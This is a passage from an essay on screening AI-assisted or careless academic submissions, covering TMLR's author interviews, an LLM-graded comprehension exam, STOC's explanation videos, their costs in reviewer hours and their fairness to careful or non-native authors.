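Joint responsibility is a serious risk for people who sign many papers. A professor who signs 30 a year, each with a 1% chance of containing an invented reference, has a 26% chance of signing at least one that does. To protect innocent co-authors, a venue could reject the whole paper but ban only whoever prepared the faulty part. Senior authors might then blame a student, so the venue would need a record of each person's contribution made before the problem was discovered.

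Reiter, in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, describes a penalty between these two. When ACL Rolling Review confirms that a paper contains an invented reference, it may also desk-reject other papers by the same authors. They then lose more than one paper, but they can submit again much sooner than under a one-year ban.

### Asking authors about their own papers

Bans depend on authors leaving proof of carelessness. An editor can look for less obvious cases by asking authors to explain their work. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TMLR's own account, Nihar Shah tried this at TMLR between August 14 and 28, 2026, with papers the journal was about to desk-reject.

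Shah informally picked ten papers. He sent the authors a short message saying that an editor would like to talk to them before review, to understand the paper better. One author withdrew their paper, another replied that they were too busy, and a third made an appointment but didn't turn up. The other seven papers' authors attended. They included undergraduates, graduate students, faculty members and independent researchers, and most of the papers had a single author.

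Shah asked each paper's authors basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, and harder ones about particular formulas, theoretical results and choices in the experiments. Only one team could answer everything. Three teams could explain the main ideas but struggled with technical details.

The remaining three papers each had a single author, who couldn't answer the basic questions. Two of them seemed to have almost no understanding of their papers, and one couldn't find where the paper supported several key results from its abstract. In a different interview, an author explaining an analysis unintentionally described p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until the result looks statistically significant.

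The author who answered everything admitted to a major error in one of the paper's main claims. TMLR rejected the paper but allowed a corrected version. It rejected the other nine without that option. Because TMLR keeps desk-rejected papers private, none of these authors was publicly embarrassed.

The trial shows that some people submit papers they can't explain, but it can't show how many. Even if the sample of seven had been random, three failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Shah chose the papers himself from a group that editors already considered poor. Some of those who didn't attend may have been unable to explain their papers, and others may have been busy. Shah also didn't interview anyone whose paper had passed the initial screen, so the trial doesn't show how often careful authors would struggle with the same questions.

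Shah concluded that the interviews gave TMLR's editors more confidence in their desk rejections, which rose from about 6% of submissions in 2023 to 53%. None of the ten papers was ready for review. This is somewhat reassuring, but if a quarter of desk-rejected papers deserved review, a random sample of ten would still include no such papers about 6% of the time.

Interviews could also help authors whose papers editors misjudge. Reiter, an editor at the computational linguistics journal TACL, says editors there may spend only 10 to 15 minutes on a paper before rejecting it for weak content. He worries that this hurts unusual or interdisciplinary papers most. An author who can explain such a paper well might persuade an editor to send it to reviewers.

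### What interviews would cost

Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or about 2.5 to 3.1 hours per paper, even with an LLM helping him understand them. The table applies this rate to a venue with 20,000 submissions, about as many as ICLR received for 2026.

The table assumes that 2,000 of the papers are careless, that automated checks flag 1,000 careless papers and 1,000 careful ones, and that only careless authors fail their interviews. Stopping a careless paper saves reviewers twelve hours. The last column shows how large a penalty, beyond losing the paper, would deter the careless author with no reputation to lose, if acceptance is worth 100.

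| Papers chosen for interviews | Interviews | Hours of interviewers' time | Reviewing hours saved | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 50,000 to 62,500 | 24,000 | None |
| A random 5% | 1,000 | 2,500 to 3,125 | 1,200 | 75 |
| Flagged only | 2,000 | 5,000 to 6,250 | 12,000 | 3 |

Interviewing everyone would take more than twice as much time as it saved, and would give each of 18,000 reviewers about three extra hours of work. Interviewing a random 5% would also take more time than it saved, so it would be worthwhile only if it deterred people. Someone with a single careless paper would usually not be selected, so to deter them, the penalty for failing an interview would have to be nearly as large as the value of an acceptance. Even a long ban wouldn't be that large a penalty for someone who plans to leave research.

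Interviews about flagged papers save about twice as much time as they take, but they would take more time than they saved if only one in five flagged papers were careless. The penalty for carelessness can be small because half of careless authors would face it. Interviews also let authors answer a false flag before it counts against them.

### Exams and videos

Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), including Shah, tested a cheaper method in *greCAPTCHA*, in which an LLM writes questions about a paper and grades the answers. The questions ask, for example, why a design choice was appropriate or when the paper's method would fail. Thirty-one researchers, mostly doctoral students, each spent up to 15 minutes answering eight questions about a paper of their own, then did the same for an unfamiliar paper they had received a day earlier.

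Participants scored an average of 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. The multiple-choice questions were nearly useless because participants could search the paper for the answers.

With the best cutoff, about 20% of authors would still fail a test on their own paper. If one author per paper took the test, 3,600 of the 18,000 careful authors at the venue in the table would fail. Even if every careless author failed too, careful authors would make up 64% of the failures. Payan and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low score alone as a violation. The venue could interview everyone who failed, but 5,600 interviews would take 14,000 to 17,500 hours.

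STOC's test of understanding leaves most of the work to authors. Each submission for 2027 must include a video in which at least one author explains the paper and its contributions. The organisers worry that people can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding them, and would then give talks at the conference without being able to answer basic questions. The video doesn't need to be polished, and STOC won't make it public. The committee will still judge the paper itself, but can consult the video if it suspects the authors don't understand AI-generated work.

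Reviewers don't have to watch every video, so the requirement takes little of their time. It would be harder to use under double-blind review, because faces and voices can identify authors. STOC avoids this problem by naming authors from the start.

Making a video also adds work to each submission. If acceptance is worth 200 hours of work, the careless author with no reputation to lose expects to gain 8 hours from a paper, and the careful student expects to gain 20. A requirement that took ten hours would stop the careless author but not the student. An unpolished video might take only three hours, especially if AI wrote the script, so the careless author would still submit.

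### Careful authors who might fail

An interview or timed exam also tests how well people perform under pressure. In the study by Payan and colleagues, three people ran out of time when tested on their own papers and scored an average of 10.4. Twelve participants mentioned typing, and three raised concerns about language or reading speed. These factors could put non-native speakers and disabled authors at a disadvantage, but the study's 31 participants are too few to show how large the effects are.

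A shy or anxious author might do even worse in a conversation with an editor who can reject the paper. The LLM's grading could also discourage people. One participant protested when the LLM rejected their account of something they had devised themselves. Another began to doubt their understanding of their own field after scoring 8.4 on an unfamiliar paper close to their own work. All three participants who did worse on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one were junior researchers.

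Venues could offer extra time, interpreters, and a choice between speaking and typing. They could also invite co-authors to attend, since three participants received questions that only a co-author could answer. Payan and colleagues suggest letting authors skip a few questions about parts they didn't work on. STOC's video suits some nervous authors better than a live interview because they can re-record it or let a co-author present it, but a sole author has to appear in it.

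### Coaching by AI

Some of these accommodations make cheating easier. After failing the basic questions in Shah's interviews, authors from two papers emailed him written answers, and Pangram classified both emails as entirely AI-generated. In a video interview, an author could let an AI listen to the questions and read its answers from the screen. Supervised test centres would make this harder, but authors would have to travel to them.

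Careless authors could also use AI to study for the test. One participant in the exam study asked an AI to explain the unfamiliar paper, but scored only 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper in their area, close to the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. Participants didn't know the exact purpose of the study and nothing important depended on their scores, so authors trying to avoid rejection would probably prepare more thoroughly.

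Someone who studies enough to pass a test of understanding has learned what the paper claims, but may not have checked whether the claims are true. Testing authors on every paper would still make it take longer to submit careless work in bulk. Careless authors with no reputation to lose would no longer find it worthwhile to submit a paper if they had to study it for more than eight hours. Careful authors would need little preparation. Better AI tutors could reduce the study time, and the test would then deter fewer people.
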